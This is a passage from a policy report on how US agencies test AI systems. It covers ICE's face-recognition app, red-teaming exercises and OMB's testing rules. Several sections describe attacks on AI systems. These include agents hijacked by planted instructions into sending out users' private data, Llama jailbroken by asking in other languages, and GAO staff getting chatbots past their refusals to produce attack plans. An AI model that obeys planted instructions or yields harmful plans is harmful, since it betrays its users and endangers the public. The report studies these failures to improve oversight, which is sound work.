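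The app's matching software comes from NEC. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app is new, but the NEC tech behind it*, NEC's algorithms have consistently ranked among the most accurate in NIST's tests, and British police have used its software in a similar way since 2023. Both facts are reasonable initial arguments for the app. A photo search with good software may also lead to fewer errors than an officer comparing a face with an old picture, or guessing.

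ICE's own evidence was much thinner. In January 2026, eight months after the launch, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the department's public list of its AI systems, had an entry for the app that classed it as high-impact, so the budget office's minimum practices applied. ICE's answers were:

| Item | ICE's answer |
|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Yes |
| Testing before deployment | In progress |
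| Impact assessment | In progress |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring | Protocols in development |
| Fail-safe | In progress |
| Appeals | Process in development |

The app had its security approval, but ICE had not finished checking how it behaved. "Testing before deployment" cannot still be in progress when officers have been carrying the app for eight months. Under operator training, the entry repeats the answer about monitoring protocols, including its misspelling of "progress". Somebody may have pasted the wrong line or picked it from a faulty menu, but the repeated answer gives no sign that anyone read the form closely.

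The department explained that the matching models belong to CBP, that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" them, and that the app "simply displays the results". The entry refers readers to CBP's entry for details. ICE wrote that the app helps officers confirm identities in the field faster when they have limited information and several separate databases to consult.

This division of labor makes some sense, because CBP runs the models and is better placed to test them, and it would be wasteful for ICE to repeat the work. But CBP cannot learn from its own tests how well ICE officers take pictures at night, how many of the people they stop are missing from the records, or what officers do when the phone shows the wrong name. Only ICE can find that out. A housing agency that borrows the food agency's test results has the same problem, but ICE's errors may lead to someone's detention.

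The size of the database makes the gap more serious. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025) cites a 404 Media report of an app with a database of 200 million images. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of all the images would produce 200 false matches on average. To keep the chance of even one false match at 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 20 billion. CBP may well use a very strict threshold or search only some of the images, but ICE's entry gives neither the threshold nor the version of NEC's software. Without them, NEC's ranking in NIST's test is little guide to how often the phone app is wrong.

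The same letter complains that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app, even though the preliminary review indicated that one was required.

### After the April deadline

Under the budget office's rules, ICE had until April 3, 2026 to complete the minimum practices or stop using the app. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) had reported the unfinished items in January. By the time DHS next updated its inventory in July, it had generally filled in the missing answers for its high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). That article describes changes to several other ICE tools, two of which the agency had retired, but does not say what happened to Mobile Fortify's tests. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment for either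 article.

Even a complete entry might not reveal much, since "in progress" counts as an answer. In February, GAO found that the January inventory contained the required information, but the records offered little detail on how immigration enforcement tools perform (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) was harsher in October, arguing that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards of transparency.

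Meanwhile, the technology was spreading faster than evidence about it. ICE planned to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify*). Some local police already had access by June (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). NIST tests NEC's algorithms, CBP runs the models, ICE supplies the app, and a local police officer who has met none of the people involved decides whether to believe the result.

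### When police treat a match as proof

A common safeguard is a rule that officers must treat a match only as a lead and confirm it by other means. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Osorio alleges that the detective relied on the match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

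In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026) describes a similar claim against police in North Dakota by a woman who spent six months in jail. Neither case has established how often such arrests happen, and people whom police wrongly identify but quickly release may never sue.

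If the allegations are true, a more accurate algorithm would have made each mistake less likely, but a phone call to check an alibi might have prevented it. NIST cannot test whether police make that call. The Kentucky judge also held that the detective did not, at that stage of the case, have the immunity that often shields officials from such suits, so he may be personally liable for an error that began with a similarity score.

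## Red teaming, from war games to chatbots

Military planners developed red teaming, computer security staff adapted it to networks, and US agencies now use it on AI models. Red teamers try to make a system fail, so they produce a list of failures rather than an error rate. NIST's face recognition tests, by contrast, measure how often software makes mistakes on photos that weren't taken to fool it.

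### War plans, networks and models

Red teaming takes its name from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department set up formal red teams, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question the assumptions in their own side's plans. The school's manual has been titled both the Red Team Handbook and the Applied Critical Thinking Handbook (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, 2025).

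A military red team plays the enemy in order to test a plan. Suppose a commander's staff assume that a bridge will still be standing when their trucks reach it. If a red team officer asks what happens if the bridge is gone, that question counts as a finding, even though nothing has failed yet. The commander must then decide whether to change the plan, and has the authority to do so.

The National Security Agency brought red teaming to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began posing as attackers to test classified systems. Here the adversary is an intruder, and a finding is a way in that the team has shown to work, such as a flaw in the software, an unlocked door or an employee who gives a password to a stranger on the phone. The system's owner has to fix the weakness, and the team can check the fix by trying again. NIST's catalog of security controls includes red team exercises,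 so the results can be part of the evidence an official reads before authorizing a system.

With an AI model, the adversary could be a criminal who wants forbidden help or a stranger who hides instructions in a document. There may also be no adversary, since many testers look for answers that would harm an ordinary user who asked an innocent question. A finding is an output that somebody judges unacceptable, and people may disagree about that, though they rarely disagree about whether a burglar got in. Responsibility for the repair is also divided. The company that built the model can retrain it, but an agency that rents it can usually only change its instructions, filter its answers or decide not to launch.

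### How the definition widened

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. Under the definition, which Singh and colleagues quote, dedicated teams most often do the testing, using adversarial methods. They look for flaws such as discriminatory outputs, undesirable behavior, risks of misuse or "limitations".

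The words "often" and "most often" in the order's definition mean that red teaming doesn't have to involve an adversary. The test of the food assistance chatbot with 300 invented applicants, described in the first part of this report, would probably qualify because it is structured and looks for a flaw, even without an attacker. An agency that reports having red-teamed a system may therefore have done almost any kind of test. The order also required companies developing large general-purpose models to red-team them and share the results. It told NIST to write "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing", as quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

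Later guidance was more specific, but agencies defined red teaming differently. In the glossary of a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) limits red teaming to human testers who use adversarial prompts or stress testing to see whether an application keeps to its guardrails, the rules about what it may and may not tell a user. An application can also break a guardrail by withholding something it should have given out, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail. *Red teaming for GenAI harms*, guidance from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, divides red teaming into four steps: an organization forms a team and sets objectives, the team enters attack prompts into the model, someone analyzes the outputs, and the organization acts on the findings.

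Ofcom also describes red teaming as a bespoke activity in which the prompts vary from model to model. This makes it harder to pass between agencies than a benchmark, because an agency can share its past prompts more easily than the skill of devising new ones.

### NIST's two exercises in 2024

NIST tried red teaming on a large scale in September and October 2024, in partnership with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include some of the event's organizers, reports that 457 people did. Entrants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a television guide reveal plot twists. NIST deliberately chose mild subjects. A plot twist, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information that a chatbot should not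 reveal.

The 30 highest scorers then went to a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, for an exercise on October 24–26. Four companies had applied to submit systems. The testers worked in two teams and had to provoke failures in six categories of risk from a NIST framework for generative AI. They also had to judge whether the framework was a useful guide for red teaming.

The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes an investigation by Wired. The targets were Meta's Llama model, a modeling platform from Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence. The Decoder reports that about 40 researchers took part over two days. That figure may include people other than the 30 selected testers, since company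 representatives also attended. In *Red Teaming 2*, a blog post on a Williams College site, one of the 30 marveled that developers now had to worry about somebody with a humanities doctorate "having the skills to break their model".

The testers also found that some categories in NIST's framework were too vaguely defined to use in practice. This was the closest they came to the old military kind of red teaming, because they were questioning the plan, and NIST was the body that needed to act.

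NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the government held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said that releasing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The participant's later post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report never came out and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. The political explanation is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources. Kennedy and colleagues still refer to the sponsor only as an undisclosed US government partner.

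The framework remained public, so other agencies could adopt its risk categories without learning which ones had failed in practice. NIST did publish its report on the milder pilot in November 2025, and a planning manual for evaluations of the same type in September 2026. An agency can now copy the format of the 2024 pilot, but it can't learn what the 30 best testers found when they moved on to commercial products.

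### Medical chatbots at the Defense Department

Humane Intelligence also ran a crowdsourced exercise for the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which announced the results in January 2025. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports that more than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three popular language models on two possible uses: summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The office had run another exercise, which paid a bounty, in spring 2024.

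The same nonprofit worked for both a civilian and a defense agency within a few months, which documents the link between them better than two similar forms would. Its staff could take what they had learned about recruiting and scoring testers from one to the other. Like the food agency, which used caseworkers, the Defense Department brought in people who knew the work. A clinician is much more likely than a hobbyist to notice that a summary has dropped a drug allergy.

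The participants found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025). That is about four per person, but the count doesn't measure how often a hospital's doctors would run into one. A larger group, or the same group with another week, would probably have found more, so comparing the 800 with Arlington's 139 doesn't show that the medical systems were worse.

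A count of the faults found also doesn't show how many remain. Two teams working separately on the same system could estimate this with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *c* faults appear on both lists, then the second team found a share *c*/*a* of the first team's faults. If it found the same share of all the faults, the total is about *ab*/*c*. Lists of 20 and 15 with 10 in common suggest 30 faults, of which the teams have found 25. With only 3 in common, the estimate rises to 100, of which they have found 32. Both teams will tend to find the easy faults, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

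The department planned to use its findings differently, by turning them into repeatable test datasets for judging future tools, according to Fox in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. Other military hospitals could then run the tests without gathering 200 people again.

### A public competition to hijack AI agents

An AI agent that reads emails, websites and files may obey instructions an attacker has planted in them, for instance by sending the attacker a user's private data. The company Gray Swan hosted a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents in this way. CAISI helped design the analysis, together with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and was to receive data from the competition for its own future tests.

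More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The number of attempts makes this less surprising. If participants spread them evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and a model that followed only one planted instruction in 5,000 would still have had about a 98% chance of failing at least once. The failures still matter to an agency because real attackers can also keep trying, but knowing that every model failed doesn't help it choose between them.

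The differences between models are more useful for that. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Certain attacks also worked across many models and tasks. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around.

The last result matters to any agency that borrows another's attacks. Suppose the food agency's team collects prompts that fool a weak chatbot, and the housing agency tries them on a stronger one. The housing chatbot may pass every test only because the attacks were too easy. Agencies should therefore collect attacks for sharing by testing the available models that are hardest to fool, and tell the receiving agency which models they used.

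### GAO's covert test

GAO usually audits government programs, but in spring 2026 its staff tested four commercial chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked how people could misuse such tools. Under the 2023 definition, red teaming is typically done in collaboration with developers. GAO's staff did not tell the companies about the test, so it was further from that practice than the exercises above.

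That November, GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that all four chatbots had produced information that could help someone plan a serious attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded in every test by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO's staff got around them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The information was not new, but the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

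GAO tested each model once, did not give every model the same scenario, and did not disclose which model received which. The results therefore show that determined staff could get past each company's safeguards, but they cannot be used to rank the companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). All four companies said their products had improved since the spring.

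GAO did not publish its prompts, for safety reasons. That is sensible, but it means other agencies can cite the result without being able to run the test themselves. GAO also cannot order the companies to change anything, although it reports to Congress, which has that power.

### When the exercise becomes a formality

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is "performative" unless an organization has a process for turning findings into improvements. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) shows how that process can fail, drawing on interviews with 17 people who work in or close to red teaming at technology companies, universities and government projects in China.

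Eleven people described red teaming that began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, any serious finding causes a delay. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team, the defenders, win. Another belonged to a team that broke into the systems behind a weather prediction tool. Managers at first thought the resulting fake disaster warnings might make good publicity, but later ordered the attacks to stop. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

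Other exercises had little chance of finding anything unexpected. An outside expert who tested a government-built chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A team could work through the whole list and meet the requirement exactly, but no list of banned words would catch the food assistance chatbot politely telling an eligible family that they do not qualify. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained the incentive, saying that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, so it aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry.

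More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and some were referred by other participants, so the study can't show how common these problems are in China, let alone in US agencies. But a US agency with a launch date has the same reason to dislike late discoveries, and a checklist is an easy way to avoid them.

Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. Even a sincere public exercise usually starts after a company has built the system, so the public can point out its flaws but has little say in whether it should have been built. The focus on prompts also draws attention away from the organization. In older forms of red teaming, testers looked at how people, routines and technology combine to cause a failure, as studies of the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger also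 did. If a tester got the food chatbot to quote last year's income limit, a red team in the older sense would also ask who was supposed to update the documents and whether that person still worked there.

### What fixed tests had missed

If red teaming were a formality, it would probably find little that ordinary tests had missed, and NIST's pilot allows a direct comparison. NIST tested applications with preset questions, with red teamers and with ordinary users, and expert annotators judged the resulting conversations. It published scores for three examples, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The figures below come only from the annotators, because the preset questions had no human tester whose opinion NIST could include.

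| Application's task | Preset questions | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| Television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

Each row is a different application, so results can be compared only within a row. For travel and television, the red teamers exposed more risk than the preset questions did. An agency that had used only the preset questions would have thought the travel planner had almost no faults.

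In meal planning, the preset questions caused more trouble than the red teamers did. The eight questions included one about cooking for a celiac patient and one about serving food "the more raw, the better", which may have been more troublesome than much of what the red teamers tried. The television task had only three preset questions, all about *Friends*. So part of the red teamers' advantage on the other tasks may have come from short, easy sets of preset questions rather than from the red teaming itself. Ordinary users came close to the red teamers on all three tasks, which is a good reason to watch some of them use a system before launch.

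The annotators sometimes struggled to say what counted as a failure, even with rules as simple as "no spoilers". Before NIST calibrated their judgments, 111 of their 741 answers (15%) were that they could not tell whether an application had broken a guardrail. A count of findings from a less careful exercise may hide many such cases.

The other exercises found failures that a fixed test could easily miss. In Arlington, testers got Llama to give out information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. An English-only benchmark of any size would have missed this. In its discussion of the hijacking competition, CAISI says that models are becoming increasingly robust to known attacks, so testing them against a fixed set of attacks shows less and less about what an inventive attacker could do.

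GAO's test exposed a problem with scoring answers one at a time. One company, discussing more than 300 of GAO's prompts, said that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections toward something less harmful. Individually, those are good results, but GAO still obtained what it was seeking. Answers that look harmless separately may add up to a harmful plan, and a benchmark that scores each one alone would give the model credit for them.

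These successes are consistent with what the interviewees said. The people who found the failures had time, freedom to improvise and, in most cases, no product of their own to launch. The Chinese testers, who had keyword lists and nervous managers, had much less time, freedom and independence from product launches.

### Measuring the failure and making someone fix it

The obvious remedy is to use red teaming to discover failures and ordinary testing to measure them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a version of this for the Defense Department. The department would keep a shared repository of benchmarks, use them throughout a model's life, red-team systems before deployment to cover gaps in the benchmarks, and standardize safety thresholds for the systems it buys.

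A tester of the food assistance chatbot might notice that it turned away a student after she mentioned a scholarship. One bad answer could be a fluke, so the staff write 100 new cases of eligible students with scholarships. The chatbot gets 20 wrong, which gives the staff an error rate of about 20% for a group that the original 300 cases barely covered. The vendor changes the chatbot's instructions, and the staff run the 100 cases again. They also rerun the original 300, because a change that fixes errors for students may cause new ones for other applicants.

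Majumdar and colleagues recommend much the same sequence: record each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new ones. They accept that an organization need not fix everything. Someone then has to decide which problems to leave unfixed, and the official who can stop the launch is the natural person to sign that decision.

Even if the staff keep the new cases from the vendor, they will need people to look for the next failure, and those people will need some protection from the pressures that Ren and colleagues describe. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers need enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do the job. Ren and colleagues would start earlier, with red teaming throughout development and research on real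 users, so that findings come while they are still easy to act on.

Making a company responsible for fixing the flaws a test finds is harder than improving the test. The companies in Arlington had volunteered their systems, and GAO tested products it does not regulate. The Defense Department had more leverage because it was considering whether to use the models in its hospitals. An agency in that position can write a contract that requires repairs by a deadline and a retest, and that gives it the right to end the contract. It has much less leverage if it asks for these terms after its staff have come to depend on the chatbot.

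## Testing rules for civilian agencies

Since 2024, OMB has ordered civilian agencies to test AI systems that could seriously affect people and to stop using any that don't meet its requirements. Much of the order resembles voluntary advice NIST published a year earlier.

### From advice to order

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any company or agency that wanted to use it. The framework groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means deciding who is responsible for an organization's AI systems and what rules apply. Mapping means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and how it could go wrong. Staff then measure those risks, with tests where possible, and manage them by deciding which to reduce, which to accept and whether to use the system at all.

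For the food assistance chatbot, governing includes naming the official who can stop the launch. Through mapping, the staff realize that wrongly telling a family they don't qualify does more harm than wrongly telling them they do. The staff measure by running the 300 cases and manage by acting on the error rate. NIST sets no limit for that rate, just as it sets none in its face recognition tests.

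OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10, made much of this compulsory. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. By December 1, 2024, it also had to assess the likely effects of its riskier systems, test their performance and reduce their risks, or stop using them. These duties closely match the four functions in NIST's framework, but the memo cites the framework only as a source of additional practices it encourages agencies to adopt. OMB's staff therefore knew the framework and probably drew on it, though common sense may explain some of the resemblance.

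A year later, under President Trump, OMB replaced that memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo told agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles, but it kept most of the safeguards as seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Its main text doesn't mention NIST's framework, so an official can now carry out every required step without having read NIST's reasons for it. This is roughly what one would expect when agencies are ordered to use a method.

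OMB had little reason to assume that agencies would comply. A 2020 executive order required them to publish inventories of their AI uses, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Three years after the order, GAO found most of the inventories incomplete or inaccurate, according to FedScoop. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration published none from 2021 through 2024.

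### How the two memos differ

Neither memo covers AI in national security systems, which have their own rules. For other systems, the main differences are these:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must reflect "expected real-world outcomes" |
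| Later testing | At least once a year and after major changes | Ongoing, "where feasible" |
| Differences between demographic groups | Separate test for rights-impacting AI | Covered in the impact assessment, with no separate test |
| People affected by rights-impacting or high-impact AI | Notice of adverse decisions, an appeal, and often a way to opt out | An appeal "when appropriate" |
| Pilots | Encouraged as a last stage of testing | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
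| Waivers | Chief AI officer must justify each one in writing | Same |
| Public reporting | Yearly inventory, with summaries of waivers and exempted uses | Same |

Losing the separate test for group differences matters because such differences are hard to see without one. Suppose an agency tries a hiring tool on 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and it passes 60 of the men and 48 of the women. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. The agency would need a larger test to be confident either way, and it is unlikely to run one unless required to.

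The memos also differ in how an agency can decide that a system falls outside the rules. Both define the covered uses by whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. The 2024 memo also listed purposes, such as medical diagnosis, for which agencies had to presume that the rules applied, and that list used the looser phrase "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The 2025 list uses "principal basis" instead, so an official can more easily conclude that a system was never on the list. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes a shift from the looser phrase to the stricter one, which is accurate for the list but not for the definition. FedScoop noted that the new list's examples no longer mentioned election integrity.

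Under the 2024 memo, only the chief AI officer could exempt a system on the list, and had to write a risk assessment and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the document if it asks. A waiver still requires a decision by the chief AI officer, a report to OMB within 30 days and annual certification. It is therefore easier for an agency to avoid a test by deciding that the system isn't high-impact than by asking for a waiver.

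### A résumé tool and the seven practices

In January 2026, ICE began using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to read and score job applicants' résumés. ICE classed the tool as high-impact, and M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. Like Mobile Fortify, the tool went into use while ICE was still testing it, according to FedScoop.

ICE could not inspect GPT-4's inner workings. In such cases, M-25-21 requires an agency to query the system and study the answers, or to give the vendor test data and get the results. ICE's recruiters could have run several hundred applications they had already judged through the tool and counted how often it gave a good candidate a low score. They could also have checked how often it mistook a person with no police experience for a former officer.

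The impact assessment requires more writing than the other practices. It must set out the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. After seeing the reviewer's comments, the official who accepts the risk signs it. This sign-off comes from computer security authorization, but here it covers a wider set of harms.

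Each practice, if done properly, would leave evidence that an auditor could check. The middle column below gives examples of this evidence for the résumé tool, and the last column shows what OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to tell OMB.

| Minimum practice | Evidence it could leave | What the inventory asks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Error rates on old applications, and a plan to reduce them | Has the agency done it? |
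| Impact assessment | The signed document, with the reviewer's comments | Is it complete, was there an independent review, and what are the potential impacts? |
| Ongoing monitoring | Repeat scores after each model update, and checks on recent applications | Is there a process? |
| Training | Records showing that recruiters know what a score means | Is there enough of it? |
| Human oversight | A rule for who reads low-scoring applications, and a log of scores that recruiters overrode | Is there a fail-safe? |
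| Appeals | Requests for human review, and how many changed the result | Is there a process? |
| Feedback | Comments from applicants and recruiters, and the changes that followed | Which steps has the agency taken? |

Only one of the nine questions, the one about potential impacts, calls for a written answer. The others are multiple choice or lists of boxes to tick. None is about what the test found. Gregory Wilshusen of GAO made the same complaint about OMB's computer security reports in 2009.

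In OMB's defense, a short form is quick to fill in, and OMB can ask for the documents behind it, though the public mostly can't. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) criticizes the descriptions of AI systems for typically running to one sentence and rarely exceeding a paragraph, which makes it hard to tell what a system does, let alone whether the agency tested it well.

### What agencies had done by April 3, 2026

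FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Several said they had finished. The Labor Department reported that it had put every practice in place for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs answered all nine questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to development.

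NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but it reported in its inventory that monitoring was still in progress and that nobody had completed an independent review. At the State Department, two high-impact uses met some of the requirements, but neither entry described an appeal process. The Environmental Protection Agency was still checking which practices it had applied.

The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had found no high-impact uses.

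The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce did not answer FedScoop or post updates. Justice and Homeland Security matter most because together they account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses in the government's 2025 inventory, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay. But agencies had known about the deadline for a year and about similar requirements for two years.

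### Reading the inventory

The inventory is a poor guide to how much AI use is risky. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses. According to Brookings, the number that agencies placed in the riskier category rose from 351 in 2024 to 445 in 2025, but their share of all uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Part of that fall comes from NASA, whose entries rose from 18 to 425. NASA said this was mainly because it had started listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 13.9%.

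Agencies also apply the label at very different rates. Veterans Affairs applied it to 215 of 367 uses, or 59%, including a voice assistant for its call center. The Department of Health and Human Services applied it to two of nearly 450, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The rates should differ, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and much of the health department's work is research, regulation and funding. But a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that officials in the two departments read the definition differently.

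Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. According to AI Analytics, 45 of the 445 high-impact uses had completed testing, 82 had testing in progress, and agencies gave no answer for the other 318. Only 16 had an established appeal process.

These figures make compliance look worse than it was. Agencies had to answer only for fully deployed systems, so many of the 318 blanks were allowed, and some corrections from April may not be in OMB's consolidated file. Some agencies may also have run tests and left the answer blank. But the 82 "in progress" answers for systems already in use are harder to excuse, because the test was supposed to come before use.

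### When a lower label is a correction

Removing the high-impact label can be the right decision. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of them Microsoft's office assistant. The output of an assistant that drafts emails and summarizes reports is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. If staff had to assess it the way they assess a tool that screens visa applicants, they would have less time to assess the screening tool.

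Agencies kept most of the old labels. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those in the riskier category had stayed there. Agencies downgraded 32 and upgraded eight. However, nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including some that help sort threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

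Only some of the changes in DHS's July 2026 update are convincing. The department downgraded a database that immigration officers search when screening visa applications, explaining that it works as an advanced search function and doesn't make decisions. The database uses facial recognition to detect fraud, so a wrong match could still start an investigation, but the department at least gave a reason that others can dispute.

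Customs and Border Protection gave no explanation when it downgraded a tool that travelers use to verify their identity. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each such decision, as far as the law allows. The agency also deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." Even if the new label was correct, deleting the answers left the public with less information about a tool that may not have changed.

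ICE used a different exemption for its license plate reader, which had been operational since September 2025. It moved the tool back to pilot status without giving a reason and removed its answers about safeguards, all of which had been "in progress". A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. ICE may have cut the program back enough to meet those conditions, but the inventory doesn't show that it did.

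A correction should explain how people use the tool and leave any finished tests in place. By that standard, the visa database is a debatable correction, while the identity tool and the license plate reader look more like ways to avoid the work. The Oak Ridge decision seems sensible, though the Department of Energy made it around the deadline and did not respond to questions about it.

The rarity of waivers fits this pattern. FedScoop found in *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) that 17 of 20 agency compliance plans described a process for granting waivers, but none said the agency had approved one. By April 2026, the Department of Energy had disclosed a waiver from independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the tool did not need one because the department had classed it as not high-impact. Some agencies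 may have met every requirement and had nothing to waive, but others could avoid the requirements without a waiver by classing their tools as not high-impact.

### Hiring tools and the missing reviewer

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that several common AI uses in hiring are generally not high-impact, including writing job announcements and evaluating applicants. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that had been applying the strict rules to any hiring tool.

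OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own judgment becomes the basis for the decision. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and OPM acknowledges that having a person involved isn't enough unless that person actually does the review.

This reasoning is persuasive for a job announcement, because an official can read the whole draft and catch a bad sentence before it harms anyone. But suppose a tool scores 1,000 applications and a recruiter carefully reads only the top 50. The recruiter has independently reviewed those 50 applicants, while the score alone has decided the outcome for the other 950. By OPM's own reasoning, the tool should then count as high-impact.

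To avoid this, the recruiter would have to read the low-scoring applications too. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,000 would take about four weeks, compared with about a day for the top 50. An agency that bought the tool to save time has a reason to read only the top 50.

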